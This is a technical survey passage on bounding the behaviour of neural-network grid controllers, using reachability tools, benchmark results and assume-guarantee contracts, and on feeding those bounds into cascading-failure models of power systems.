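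Few existing controllers were probably trained this way. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes reachability analysis in training as relatively underexplored. A planner who receives a finished controller from a vendor will probably face a situation like the 412-second case, or a worse one.

### Little change since 2025

The 2025 round used the same 12 benchmarks and the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the four tools from 2026 plus NNV. Those four tools' verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026.

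The main improvement in 2026 was JuliaReach's speed. Its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on the cart with a rotating weight from 232 seconds to 66. Part of this gain reversed an earlier slowdown, since the same problems had taken 25 minutes and 184 seconds in 2024. Changes to the Julia programming language had slowed the old code, and the developers rewrote the libraries in response. CROWN-Reach's time on the quadrotor has stayed within a second of its 2024 figure.

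In 2024, CORA could not verify the ordinary navigation controller, but it now does so by repeatedly splitting the set.

The methods may still be improving even though the verdicts have held steady. Only two of the 23 problems are still open, so the benchmarks leave little room for new successes. Sasaki and colleagues kept the same problems to make results comparable from year to year, and they now call for harder ones with larger networks and more complicated plants. Until those exist, the competition can't show how the tools would handle a controller with hundreds of inputs.

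### How far this is from a cascade

The competition's horizons run from 0.4 to 40 simulated seconds, but cascading failures can last much longer. In the North American blackout of August 2003, a little over an hour passed between the first of the key line failures in Ohio and the end of the cascade. A battery controller that takes a reading every four seconds would act about 1,000 times in that time, twice as many as the CartPole controller does in its benchmark. The final and fastest phase took about seven minutes, or roughly 100 readings. That is closer to what the tools can manage, but still twice as many steps as they have verified from the full starting set of any benchmark.

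The number of state variables is another obstacle. The competition's largest plants have 12. The standard 118-bus test grid has 54 synchronous machines, so a model that includes only the angle and speed of each one has 108 state variables before adding any batteries or controllers.

Current tools can also bound larger plants, at least over short horizons. Besides the 72-variable group of quadcopters, Shen and Chou's DiffReach bounded a robot arm with 40 state variables for 100 steps, or one simulated second. The computed range for the tip of the arm was 75 percent wider than the sampled range in one direction and 96 percent wider in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces cut these figures to 53 and 44 percent. The quadcopters' ranges were tighter than that even without splitting, so the plant's structure matters as well as its size.

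None of the 12 benchmarks is a power system, and almost all of the plants follow the same equations throughout. The exception is an aircraft collision-avoidance problem that switches between neural networks, and handling it in CORA and JuliaReach required special code. In a cascading failure, the equations change every time a line trips, and the order of the trips may depend on what the controllers do.

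A controller in a DC cascade model is easier to bound than these comparisons suggest, because the model doesn't simulate generator motion. If the modeler can specify which states the controller might encounter after each trip, a tool only has to bound the neural network's output over those states. This is much closer to the problems in VNN-COMP, where tools handle far larger neural networks. The hard part is then justifying the chosen region of states.

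## In what form can the bound enter a model of a whole infrastructure?

Once a tool has bounded the controller over a chosen region of states, the bound still has to be put in a form the cascade model can compute with. *Robust Control of Cascading Power Grid Failures using Stochastic Approximation* (Bienstock and Grebla, 2015) gives a generic template for a DC cascade, in which each stage starts by computing the line flows.

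The envelope enters the model at the flow calculation. The battery can inject any amount of power that the envelope allows at its bus, rather than one known amount, so each line has a range of possible flows. The width of that range depends heavily on the form of the envelope, even when the tool has bounded the neural network perfectly.

### Boxes, tables of boxes and affine bounds

On the three-bus grid, suppose the battery at C delivers 15 MW, so C imports 75 MW and the direct line carries 50 MW, 5 MW below its limit. Demand at C then rises by d, where d is between 0 and 20 MW. The controller reads the local demand, and a tool has shown that the controller raises the battery's output by 0.8d, to within 1 MW.

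The import changes by whatever the battery doesn't cover:

d − (0.8d ± 1) = 0.2d ± 1.

For d between 0 and 20, this lies between −1 and 5 MW.

A box bound discards the dependence on d. It limits the battery's extra output only to between −1 and 17 MW, so the model has to combine any value in that range with any value of d. The import could therefore change by anything from 0 − 17 = −17 MW to 20 + 1 = 21 MW. At the lower extreme, the battery delivers 17 MW more although demand hasn't risen. At the upper extreme, it cuts its output by 1 MW while demand rises by 20 MW. The controller does neither, but including these cases widens the range from 6 MW to 38 MW.

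A lookup table is a compromise that divides the range of d into intervals and stores a box for each one. If the intervals are w MW wide, the change in import lies between −1 − 0.8w and 5 + 0.8w.

| Form of the envelope | Change in import (MW) | Flow on the direct line (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −17 to 21 | 38.7 to 64.0 |
| Table of 4 boxes | −5 to 9 | 46.7 to 56.0 |
| Table of 20 boxes | −1.8 to 5.8 | 48.8 to 53.9 |
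| Affine bound | −1 to 5 | 49.3 to 53.3 |

The line's limit is 55 MW, so the affine bound and the table of 20 boxes prove that it doesn't trip. With one box or four, the result is inconclusive. Seven boxes would be enough here, but tables grow quickly with the number of readings. Twenty intervals for each of three readings make 8,000 boxes.

Tables work with any software that can handle one box at a time, and they can follow a controller whose response bends sharply, which a single affine bound might enclose loosely. But the model must run separately for each interval, because merging the intervals before the flow calculation gives the single box again.

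An affine bound is useful only if the larger model tracks the variables in it. A DC cascade model computes voltage angles and line flows but not frequency. Suppose the battery's extra output were 0.8d − 2f ± 0.5, where f is the frequency deviation and lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The modeler would have to replace 2f with its range, which gives 0.8d ± 1, a bound that depends only on demand. If the controller read only frequency and charge, a DC model that tracked neither would have to use a box.

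### Controllers that choose from a list

For a controller that picks from a list of actions, such as disconnecting a particular line, the envelope is the set of actions it could choose somewhere in the region.

One example is VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the ARCH competition, which advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. Every second, a small neural network takes the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the pilot's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet as inputs. It scores each of nine possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. There are nine such networks, and the latest advisory determines which one runs next.

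To find the list of possible advisories, a tool can bound the scores over a region and rule out any advisory that always scores lower than some other one. Bounding the difference between two scores is better than comparing their separate ranges. If one score runs from 5 to 7 and another from 4 to 6, the ranges overlap, yet the first score may be exactly 1 higher in every state.

Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible, so it has a single sequence of advisories to follow. If two remained possible at each of the benchmark's 10 steps, there could be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. The number of sequences would grow the same way in a grid model, and each switching action would also change the grid itself.

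The pilot's response is also a list, for most advisories a list of three possible accelerations. The requirement covers every choice, which could mean as many as 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Tools in the competition may therefore fix one acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the "worst" one, which takes the aircraft closer to the other aircraft.

The choice of acceleration rule affects the verdict. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the requirement holds if the pilot uses the middle acceleration, and both found a violation if the pilot uses the worst one. A proof under either rule covers only a pilot who follows that rule. For the same reason, a cascade modeler can't safely replace an envelope with its midpoint.

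### Propagating sets through the grid model

A modeler can run a cascade model with an envelope by propagating sets through the model, optimizing for the worst case, or sampling actions. Propagation replaces each uncertain number in the flow calculation with a set.

Power engineers already do this for uncertain loads and generation. A tutorial from the IEEE Italy Section (2015) warns that ordinary interval arithmetic gives over-pessimistic results in power-flow studies, because it loses the correlations between quantities. Vaccaro, Canizares and Villacci (2010), in *An Affine Arithmetic-Based Methodology for Reliable Power Flow Analysis*, use affine arithmetic instead. Like a zonotope, it writes every quantity in terms of shared symbols, which here stand for the sources of uncertainty. The battery example becomes:

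- rise in demand: 10 + 10s₁
- extra battery output: 8 + 8s₁ + s₂
- change in import: 2 + 2s₁ − s₂

The last line ranges from −1 to 5 because most of the s₁ terms cancel. In principle, a tool that bounds the controller with zonotopes could pass its result directly to an affine power-flow calculation and keep the shared symbols.

In a DC model, line flows are linear functions of the injections, so this calculation adds no error as long as the grid stays the same. In the AC equations, each nonlinear operation adds an error term. The tutorial lists the choice of symbols and the remaining overestimation among the open problems. Vaccaro and Canizares report smaller approximation errors and better enclosures in *An Affine Arithmetic-Based Framework for Uncertain Power Flow and Optimal Power Flow* (2017). According to *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult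 optimization problems* (2020), affine arithmetic is very efficient in global optimization but tricky to implement.

Reachability software can also do part of this work. *Linear State Estimation in Presence of Bounded Uncertainties* (2025) used CORA's interval arithmetic to bound estimates of a grid's voltages and currents when the recorded line data were wrong by up to 30 percent. That study did not include a controller in the loop.

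Propagation keeps the guarantee if every operation is sound. Propagation gets harder when the range of flows on a line includes the line's limit, because the model must then follow both the case where the line trips and the case where it doesn't.

### Optimizing over the envelope

The modeler can also use a solver to find the largest and smallest flow on each line. Tio, Hill and Ma (2019) do this for DC power flow in *Grid Inadequacy Assessment against Power Injection Diversity*. The injection at each bus can lie anywhere between two limits, which can represent uncertain demand, renewable generation or the charging and discharging capability of storage. All the injections must sum to zero. Each line needs two linear programs, one for the largest flow in each direction, so their 118-bus grid with 186 lines needs 372.

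When injections can vary this freely, overloads are easy to find. On a 6-bus grid, every line but one could overload. On the 118-bus grid, overloads could be ruled out only while total demand stayed below 223 MW, about 6 percent of its maximum. These limits allow any generator to serve any load without coordination. A controller's envelope could provide some of that coordination.

An affine bound fits into such a program as two more constraints. If b is the battery's extra output, they are

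0.8d − 1 ≤ b ≤ 0.8d + 1.

Maximizing the change in import, d − b, then gives 5 MW, at d = 20 and b = 15. With the box constraint −1 ≤ b ≤ 17, the maximum is 21 MW. A lookup table or a list of actions needs yes-or-no variables, which turn the linear program into a mixed-integer program that is slower to solve.

*Optimizing Flexibility in Power Systems by Maximizing the Region of Manageable Uncertainties* (Zingler, Fliscounakis and colleagues, 2024) reverses the problem by looking for the largest region of uncertain injections that a grid can handle without violating its limits. It uses the DC approximation partly because rigorous bounds require globally optimal solutions, which take a lot of computation to find for nonlinear models.

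The same reversal could save work on an envelope. In the example, the direct line stays within its limit as long as the import rises by no more than 7.5 MW. If the battery supplies 0.8d ± e, the largest rise is 4 MW + e, so e can be as large as 3.5 MW. A verifier then only has to confirm that the controller stays within 3.5 MW of 0.8d, and the modeler doesn't need the tightest possible envelope. VNN-COMP's aircraft taxiing benchmark includes questions of the same kind.

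Optimization can also cover a whole cascade. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, search for the initial disturbance that causes the worst DC cascade on grids of 9 and 14 buses. One could similarly search for the worst sequence of actions within an envelope.

Optimization keeps the guarantee only if the solver proves that no worse case exists, as linear and mixed-integer solvers can. A search that finds a bad case shows only that the outcome can be at least that bad. This difference matters especially for AC models. *A range arithmetic-based optimization model for power flow analysis under interval uncertainty* (2013) obtains the lower and upper bounds on power-flow solutions from two optimization problems and accounts for the generators' limits on reactive power. If a solver stopped at a local optimum of such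 a problem, the resulting range could be too narrow.

### Sampling actions from the envelope

Sampling is the easiest method to set up. The modeler runs an ordinary simulation many times, drawing an action from the envelope whenever the controller would act. No part of the grid model has to change.

This loses the guarantee even if the envelope itself is sound, because the runs cover only some of the actions it allows.

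The gap can be large when several controllers act together. Suppose a line overloads only if ten batteries all have outputs in the lowest tenth of their ranges. If the modeler draws each output independently and uniformly, this happens on average once in 10 billion runs, so a million runs would almost certainly miss it. The real controllers might cause the overload far more often, because they could all respond to the same disturbance in the same way.

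A directed search is more efficient, though it still proves nothing about the cases it doesn't try. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to steer simulated ships toward another ship and expose failures in its collision-avoidance system. Even undirected sampling finds failures when they are common. Tio and colleagues checked over three million combinations of injections on the 6-bus grid and found overloads in a third of them.

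A failure found by sampling may come from actions the network would never take, so the modeler has to run the network itself on the same states to check whether the failure is real. For the same reason, the share of failing runs does not estimate the probability of a blackout.

Sampling is still a useful first check. If it finds failures, no proof based on that envelope can succeed, and the modeler should tighten the envelope before trying one.

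### When the cascade leaves the region

Jafarpour and colleagues call a bound "localized" if it holds only for sets of states inside a stated box. In the battery example, the box covers increases in demand of up to 20 MW. If another failure transfers more customers to C and demand rises by 30 MW, the formula 0.8d ± 1 gives an extra output of 23 to 25 MW, but nobody has proved that the controller's extra output stays in that range.

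At each stage, the cascade model should therefore compare the possible readings with the region. If any lie outside it, the modeler can have the tool compute a new bound. This may take only seconds for a small controller, but a study of 10,000 cascades with five stages and ten controllers could need 500,000 bounds, which would take almost six days at one second each. Computing a table of bounds for the most likely regions in advance would avoid much of this delay.

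The alternative is to use the physical limits of the actuator, the equipment that carries out the controller's commands, since these always hold. If the battery can charge or discharge at up to 40 MW, its total output lies between −40 and 40 MW. With demand at C now 120 MW, the import lies between 80 and 160 MW and the direct line carries between 53 and 107 MW. These bounds are sound but too wide to determine whether the line trips.

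Zingler and colleagues' model includes the same kind of limit for generators. The generators share any imbalance in fixed proportions until one reaches its limit, and then the others make up the difference.

The battery delivers zero power if protective equipment disconnects it. Its physical range includes zero, but a computed envelope may not. The earlier envelope of 9 to 21 MW, for instance, is valid only while the battery stays connected, so a cascade model that allows the battery to trip must add zero as a possible output. A model that tracks the battery's charge can also narrow the physical range, because an empty battery cannot discharge.

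When one team passes an envelope to another, the region needs to go with it. *Towards a Common Standard for Uncertainty Quantification* (Bajand, Larsson and colleagues) proposes a file format that could be a starting point. It records a simulation model's operational domain, the conditions in which people can use the model, alongside information about uncertainty. The paper's example is a hydraulic valve with a domain of 0 to 900 milliamps of control current and 0 to 20 bar of tank pressure. The uncertainty study covered only ten points in this domain, all at 1 bar and between 345 and 525 milliamps. The format records the operational domain separately from the region studied, and an envelope would need the same separation. So far, however, the draft handles only uncertain parameters, and its examples describe them with probability distributions and use sampling.

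### A fast controller in a slow cascade model

A controller that acts every second makes 300 decisions during a five-minute cascade stage. Following the reachable set through all of them would be hard for current tools, which could not prove that the requirement held for 40 one-second steps in the spacecraft docking benchmark.

An envelope over a region can avoid this. If the loop stays in the region for the whole stage, one bound on the controller covers every reading, whether there are 3 or 300. The modeler has to prove that the loop stays there, for example by finding an invariant set.

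The modeler must also decide which part of the stage the flow calculation represents. When demand at C jumps, the battery holds its old output until the next reading, up to a second later. Until then, the import rises by the full amount d, so the direct line could carry as much as 63.3 MW. The range of −1 to 5 MW applies only after the controller has responded. A line usually takes minutes to overheat, so a model of thermal overloads can probably leave out the first second, but a model with fast protective relays must include it.

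Slow variables pose a different problem because small uncertainties in power add up to larger ones in energy. Suppose demand rises by 20 MW for five minutes. The affine bound puts the battery's extra output between 15 and 17 MW, so it supplies between 1.25 and 1.42 megawatt-hours (MWh) of extra energy. The box bound of −1 to 17 MW gives a range of −0.08 to 1.42 MWh. Each five-minute stage therefore widens the range of possible charge by 1.5 MWh with the box bound and by 0.17 MWh with the affine bound. After enough stages, the box-based calculation may include an empty battery that the controller would never allow.

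### Co-simulation with sets

Models of a whole infrastructure often combine separate programs, perhaps one for the grid and another for a communication network. In co-simulation, each program runs on its own for a short interval, and then they exchange values. Many tools connect through a standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). Le Coënt, Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2021), in *Guaranteed master for interval-based cosimulation*, observe that FMI does not allow guaranteed simulation. They developed a method in which the programs exchange boxes:

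1. Guess a box for each component that might contain all its states during the next interval.
2. For each component, bound everything it could do in that interval if the others stayed in their boxes.
3. If every result lies inside the corresponding guess, the boxes are valid. Otherwise, use the results as new guesses and repeat.
4. Run each component in detail, with the other components' boxes as its inputs.

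The second step resembles an assume-guarantee contract, in which a component promises to stay within limits as long as its inputs do.

This is a natural way to connect fast and slow components, because a fast component can take many small steps within an interval and pass on one box that covers them all. The method also allows inputs to vary freely within a box, so it could use a box bound on a neural controller without any change.

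In *Guaranteed co-simulation of continuous-time dynamical systems* (2020), the same researchers tested the approach on a floor-heating system with 11 state variables and valves that switch every 15 minutes. Over ten switches, splitting the system into components cut the computing time from 8.0 to 6.0 seconds and made the final set 11 percent larger. With a more accurate integration method, splitting cut the time from 27.6 to 17.9 seconds and made the final set 6 percent larger.

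However, the valves followed a fixed schedule. The method can handle switches at known times but not switches that depend on the state, such as a line tripping when its flow passes a limit. It also requires the equations of every component, and the underlying integration is practical only up to about 50 variables.

Vendors often supply models without their equations. For such models, Bogomolov, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability analysis of FMI models using data-driven dynamic sensitivity*, use simulations to measure how strongly a model's path depends on its starting state, then build sets around a simulated path. Their method works with coupled FMI models, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Of the eleven earlier methods they compare it with, only the one by Le Coënt and colleagues handles separate components, and it is also the only one that gives a full guarantee.

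A DC cascade model on its own needs simpler methods because it has no differential equations to enclose. Linear programs like those of Tio and colleagues can already bound its flows between trips. A controller's affine bound would add only a few constraints to such a program, though no published study appears to have combined the two.

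## How does the error grow when controlled components are coupled?

A grid may have dozens of controlled batteries, and each controller's readings depend partly on what the other batteries do. If a tool can only bound one battery's output between 9 and 21 MW, the neighboring controllers' frequency and line-flow readings could fall anywhere in a range. Their outputs then become less certain, which can make the first battery's output less certain still.

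### The gain matrix

For a single loop, the width of the state's interval followed w⁺ = ρw plus a fixed error per step. With several components, each width depends on the others as well. Suppose there are n components with one state variable each, and component i moves to

xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ + error,

where the error lies in an interval of width gᵢ. The coefficients describe the closed loop, so they already include the linear part of each controller's affine bound. If xⱼ can be anywhere in an interval of width wⱼ, the term aᵢⱼxⱼ covers an interval of width |aᵢⱼ|wⱼ. The widths of the terms add up, so

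wᵢ⁺ = |aᵢ₁|w₁ + |aᵢ₂|w₂ + … + |aᵢₙ|wₙ + gᵢ.

The gain matrix M is the table of the absolute values |aᵢⱼ|. Each entry gives the amount by which uncertainty in component j widens component i in one step. If the components are nonlinear, the entry is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, and the widths obey

w⁺ ≤ Mw + g.

After k steps, w(k) ≤ Mᵏw(0) + (I + M + … + Mᵏ⁻¹)g, where I is the identity matrix. The long-run behavior of this bound depends on M's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. This is the factor by which each multiplication by M eventually scales the widths. If it is below 1, the initial widths stop mattering and the bound settles at (I − M)⁻¹g. If it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The spectral radius never exceeds the largest row sum of M, so the widths stay bounded if every row sums to less than 1.

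In the frequency example, the battery left 0.4 of the deviation after each control period, and the affine bound added 0.06 to the width. The grid might have many such areas, with 0.2 of each area's deviation carrying over to each neighbor in the next period. If every area has the same number of neighbors, the row sums are all equal, and their common value is the spectral radius.

| Neighbors per area | Spectral radius | Width over a long horizon |
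|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | settles at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | settles at 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | settles at 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.0 | grows by 0.06 per period |
| 4 | 1.2 | grows exponentially |

The row for two neighbors describes a ring of areas, and the row for four describes a square lattice that wraps around at its edges. A real grid doesn't wrap around, so areas at its edges have fewer neighbors, which limits the error. In a 3-by-3 square without wrapping, only the middle area has four neighbors, and the spectral radius is 0.97. The widths settle at 1.3 in the corners, 1.8 along the sides and 2.5 in the middle, which is 25 times the width for an isolated area. In a 4-by-4 square the spectral radius is 1.05, and the widths grow without limit. A method that works on a small piece of a grid therefore may not work on the whole grid.

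A diverging bound may still be useful for a short time. With four neighbors and an exactly known starting state, its width is only 0.45 after five periods, but it reaches 1.6 after 10 periods and 11 after 20.

### Chains and loops

In a chain, each component influences only the ones further along. If the components are numbered in order, the entries of M above the diagonal are zero, and the spectral radius is the largest self-gain, the factor by which a component's own width carries over. The widths then stay bounded over time no matter how strong the coupling is.

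The widths can still become very large along the chain. Suppose that at each step, a component's new width is 0.4 times its old width, plus 0.06, plus c times the width of the component before it. The first component's width settles at 0.1, and each later width settles at 0.1 plus c/0.6 times the previous component's width. With c = 0.2, the widths level off at 0.15 along the chain. With c = 0.9, each width is 1.5 times the one before plus 0.1, so the tenth is 11.3.

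Connecting the last component back to the first turns the chain into a loop. With c = 0.2, little changes, and every width settles at 0.15. With c = 0.9, the spectral radius becomes 1.3 and all the widths diverge. In a single loop, the widths stay bounded if the product of the factors c/(1 − self-gain) around the loop is less than 1. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition.

When loops overlap, checking each one separately can miss divergence, whereas the spectral radius accounts for all of them together. In the lattice with four neighbors per area, each factor is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the product around any single loop is at most 1/9. The widths still diverge because every area belongs to many loops.

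In a DC cascade model, the feedback loops run through the line flows. On the three-bus grid, an extra 1 MW from a battery at C reduces the flow on the direct line by 2/3 MW, and an extra 1 MW from a battery at B reduces it by 1/3 MW. Suppose both controllers read the flow on that line, and each raises its output by 0.6 MW for every extra megawatt of flow, give or take 1 MW. The gains on each controller's next output are then 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 from the battery at C and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 from the battery at B. Each row of M adds up to 0.6, so if nothing else is uncertain, the width of each battery's output range settles at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 MW.

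Three such batteries at C, with none at B, would have a row sum of 1.2, so the bound would diverge. In this case the real system would diverge too, because all three batteries would respond in full to the same change in flow. Together they would overcorrect by more each time until they reached their power limits.

### Couplings that cancel

The bound can also diverge when the real system is stable. Suppose two components follow

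x₁⁺ = 0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂

x₂⁺ = −0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂.

Each step rotates the pair (x₁, x₂) by about 60 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of √(0.4² + 0.7²), or about 0.81. The gain matrix has 0.7 in both off-diagonal entries, so each row adds up to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and the box widths grow by 10 percent per step. If both widths start at 1 and the tool adds no other error, the computed widths are 2.6 after 10 steps, while the true widths are 0.16.

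The difference comes from the minus sign. Over two steps, x₁ affects itself directly by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and through x₂ by 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49, for a total of −0.33. Taking absolute values gives 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65. This is the wrapping effect again, but the rotation now spans two components.

Some couplings in power grids are stabilizing. When an area's frequency rises above its neighbors', it exports more power, which pulls its frequency back down. A modeler who treated the area and its connecting lines as separate components would lose this effect.

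A diverging bound therefore doesn't show whether the grid itself is unstable. In the lattice with four neighbors, a stable grid and an unstable one can have the same gain matrix. If every coupling is positive, a deviation shared by all areas grows by 20 percent per period. If the two couplings between each pair of neighbors have opposite signs, deviations shrink by at least 10 percent per period.

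Analyzing the two components together keeps the error from growing without limit. If the tool combines the equations for two steps before computing a box, the row sums become 0.33 + 0.56 = 0.89, and with an added error of 0.06 per step the widths settle at about 1.15. With a zonotope that keeps every link between the two components, they settle at about 0.38. But the tool then has to work with the equations of all the coupled components at once, which takes a lot of computation if the group is large.

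### A platoon of 50 vehicles

Jafarpour and colleagues measured how computing time grows with the number of components, using a model of a platoon of vehicles moving in a plane. Each vehicle has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. A neural network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and each of the others follows the vehicle in front using a simple formula based on the gap and the difference in speed. The table gives the time in seconds needed to bound 1.5 seconds of motion.

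| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection method | Interaction method | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach also had an easier problem, since their versions left out the small random disturbances and the limit on acceleration. The interval methods handle more state variables.

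There is less evidence on tightness. Jafarpour and colleagues show the computed sets only for nine vehicles and do not report the sets' widths numerically. The interaction method's sets are visibly tighter than the interconnection method's, as in the two-state example.

Only the leader has a neural controller, so the tool has to bound one network with four inputs whether the platoon has one vehicle or 50. If every vehicle had its own network and the single-vehicle times added up, the interconnection method would still be fast, taking about 15 seconds for 50 vehicles and probably longer if each network also read its neighbor's state. A more serious limitation is that the platoon is a chain. The leader does not respond to the vehicles behind it, so no error returns to the neural network. A grid in which every battery affects the frequency that every other controller reads would be a much harder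 test.

*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) comes closer to this. It computes over-approximations for whole systems under distributed neural control, in which the components have their own controllers, and uses a platoon and a power network as examples. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had explicitly addressed the reachability of such systems. The six quadcopters that Shen and Chou modeled also influenced one another in loops, and their computed sets stayed fairly tight. This suggests that loops are manageable, at least over short horizons, if the tool keeps the links between components.

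### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract lets engineers check each component separately, because the component's guarantees need to hold only while the assumptions about its inputs do. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) compares such a contract to a datasheet. A behavior envelope is already such a contract for the controller alone, because it guarantees that the output stays within the bound as long as the readings stay in the region.

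In the ring of areas, each area could have the following contract: if both neighbors' frequency deviations are within ±0.2, this area's deviation stays within ±0.2. To check it, an engineer needs only the area's own equation. The largest possible deviation after one period is

0.4 × 0.2 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.03 = 0.19,

which is within the limit. With four neighbors the result is 0.27, and the contract fails. No other limit would work either, because a limit of L always leads to a possible deviation of 1.2L + 0.03.

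In general, limits L₁ to Lₙ work for all the components together if ML + g/2 ≤ L, where g is halved because the limits measure distance from zero rather than full width. If every component adds some error, such limits exist only if the spectral radius of M is below 1. Contracts made of fixed boxes and checked one step at a time must therefore meet the same small-gain condition as the widths.

Contracts have other advantages, though. An engineer can check each one with whatever method suits that component, including one that tracks links among the component's own variables. Vendors can state a contract without revealing how the controller works. If a vendor retrains a network, the engineer has to recheck only that component's contract. Incer and colleagues explain that a property that follows from the contracts holds for any set of components that satisfy them.

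Assumptions can cover timing as well as limits. Incer and colleagues study a pendulum with two controllers, one planning a path and the other following it, on separate processors with their own clocks. The system worked while it met the constraints derived from the contracts and failed when it violated them. A grid controller might similarly need to assume that its frequency reading is no more than a few seconds old.

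### Circular assumptions

When components form a chain, an engineer can check their contracts in order, because each component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. In a loop, no contract can be checked first, because each assumption depends on another component's guarantee. For example, area A may be guaranteed to stay within its limits as long as area B does, and vice versa. These two guarantees don't rule out both areas leaving their limits at the same moment.

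That can happen in a mathematical model. Take two components with

dx₁/dt = √|x₂| and dx₂/dt = √|x₁|,

both starting at 0. Each stays at 0 as long as the other does, so both satisfy the contract "stay at 0 if the other stays at 0." But x₁ = x₂ = t²/4 also solves the equations. Both components leave 0 together, and neither violates its contract.

The remedy is to require slightly more from each component. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) distinguishes weak from strong satisfaction of a contract. Under weak satisfaction, if the assumptions hold up to time t, the guarantee also holds up to time t. Strong satisfaction extends the guarantee to t + δ, for some fixed δ greater than 0.

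The extra time breaks the circle. Suppose A and B both start within their limits. Strong satisfaction keeps both within them for a time δ. The assumptions have then held up to δ, so the guarantees hold up to 2δ, then 3δ, and so on. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) proves its result for connected systems in this way, one short interval at a time. According to *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024), weak satisfaction is enough for chains but generally not for feedback loops. (The paper calls a chain a "cascade," which has nothing to do with cascading failure.)

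Many models meet the stronger requirement without special effort. In the ring of areas, limits at one reading imply limits at the next, so the guarantee is always one period ahead of the assumption. Models in continuous time can instead rely on a theorem that *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) takes from earlier work. It shows that contracts for staying inside a set combine around loops if the equations are locally Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are limited near every point. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. Networks built from ReLUs have limited slopes, so they don't cause this problem.

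### Finding contracts that fit together

Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) point out in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that checking given contracts is much easier than finding suitable ones, especially when the components form a loop. If a component's assumption is too narrow, its neighbors can't meet it, and if it is too wide, the component can't keep its own guarantee.

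For weakly coupled linear systems, Ghasemi and colleagues describe the contracts with zonotopes whose sizes depend on adjustable parameters. The parameter values for which all the contracts fit together form a convex set, so a descent search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a solution. Each step requires only a small optimization problem for each component. The method also designs the controllers, which are not neural networks and adjust their outputs according to the component's position in its zonotope.

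For each component, Tan and colleagues' algorithm computes the largest range of inputs under which it can certify the component as safe. It then shrinks the neighbors' allowed regions to match, and repeats. If the connections between components form no loops, the algorithm always finishes, and it fails only if no contracts of the type it searches for exist. With loops, any contracts it finds are valid, but in general a failure does not rule out that such contracts exist. Tan and colleagues suggest merging some components after a failure and trying again. Merging would help with the pair coupled by 0.7 and −0.7, because the signs could then cancel inside the merged component.

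### A DC microgrid

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method on a small power system. The method starts from the largest disturbance that each component can withstand while still meeting its requirement. It then treats the influence of the component's neighbors as a disturbance and divides the tolerance among the neighbors.

In both the ring and lattice examples, an area that must stay within ±0.2 can tolerate a total influence of 0.2 − 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.09 from its neighbors. In the ring, each of the two neighbors may contribute 0.045, which corresponds to a deviation of 0.225. The existing limit of 0.2 already ensures this, so the search ends. In the lattice, each of the four neighbors may contribute only 0.0225, so the limit for every area has to fall to about 0.11. The next round lowers it to 0.047. An area can't tolerate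 any influence at that level, so the search ends without a contract.

The microgrid has five units connected by direct-current lines. Two are controlled power sources of up to 8 kilowatts, and three are loads of about 0.3 kilowatts each. Every voltage must be within 45 volts of the nominal 450 volts at step 15. Monir and colleagues found contracts that guarantee this. The influence each unit can tolerate from its neighbors ranges from ±24.7 volts for one load to ±75.7 volts for another. Four simulations from random starting points were consistent with the guarantee.

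The sources' inputs were set to stabilize the voltages, and no unit had a neural controller. The original requirement applies only at step 15 and does not limit later voltages. With more than two components, the method may not find the widest possible assumptions, because someone must choose how to divide each component's tolerance among its neighbors.

### The New England 39-bus grid

Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani (2023), in *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System*, applied contracts to a standard test grid with 10 generators and 46 lines. They divided it into three areas with nine state variables each. Nine variables were too many for their design method, so they replaced each area's model with a three-variable one and computed a bound on the difference in frequency between the two. The controllers direct energy storage or electric vehicles to support the grid after a sudden loss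 of 100 MW.

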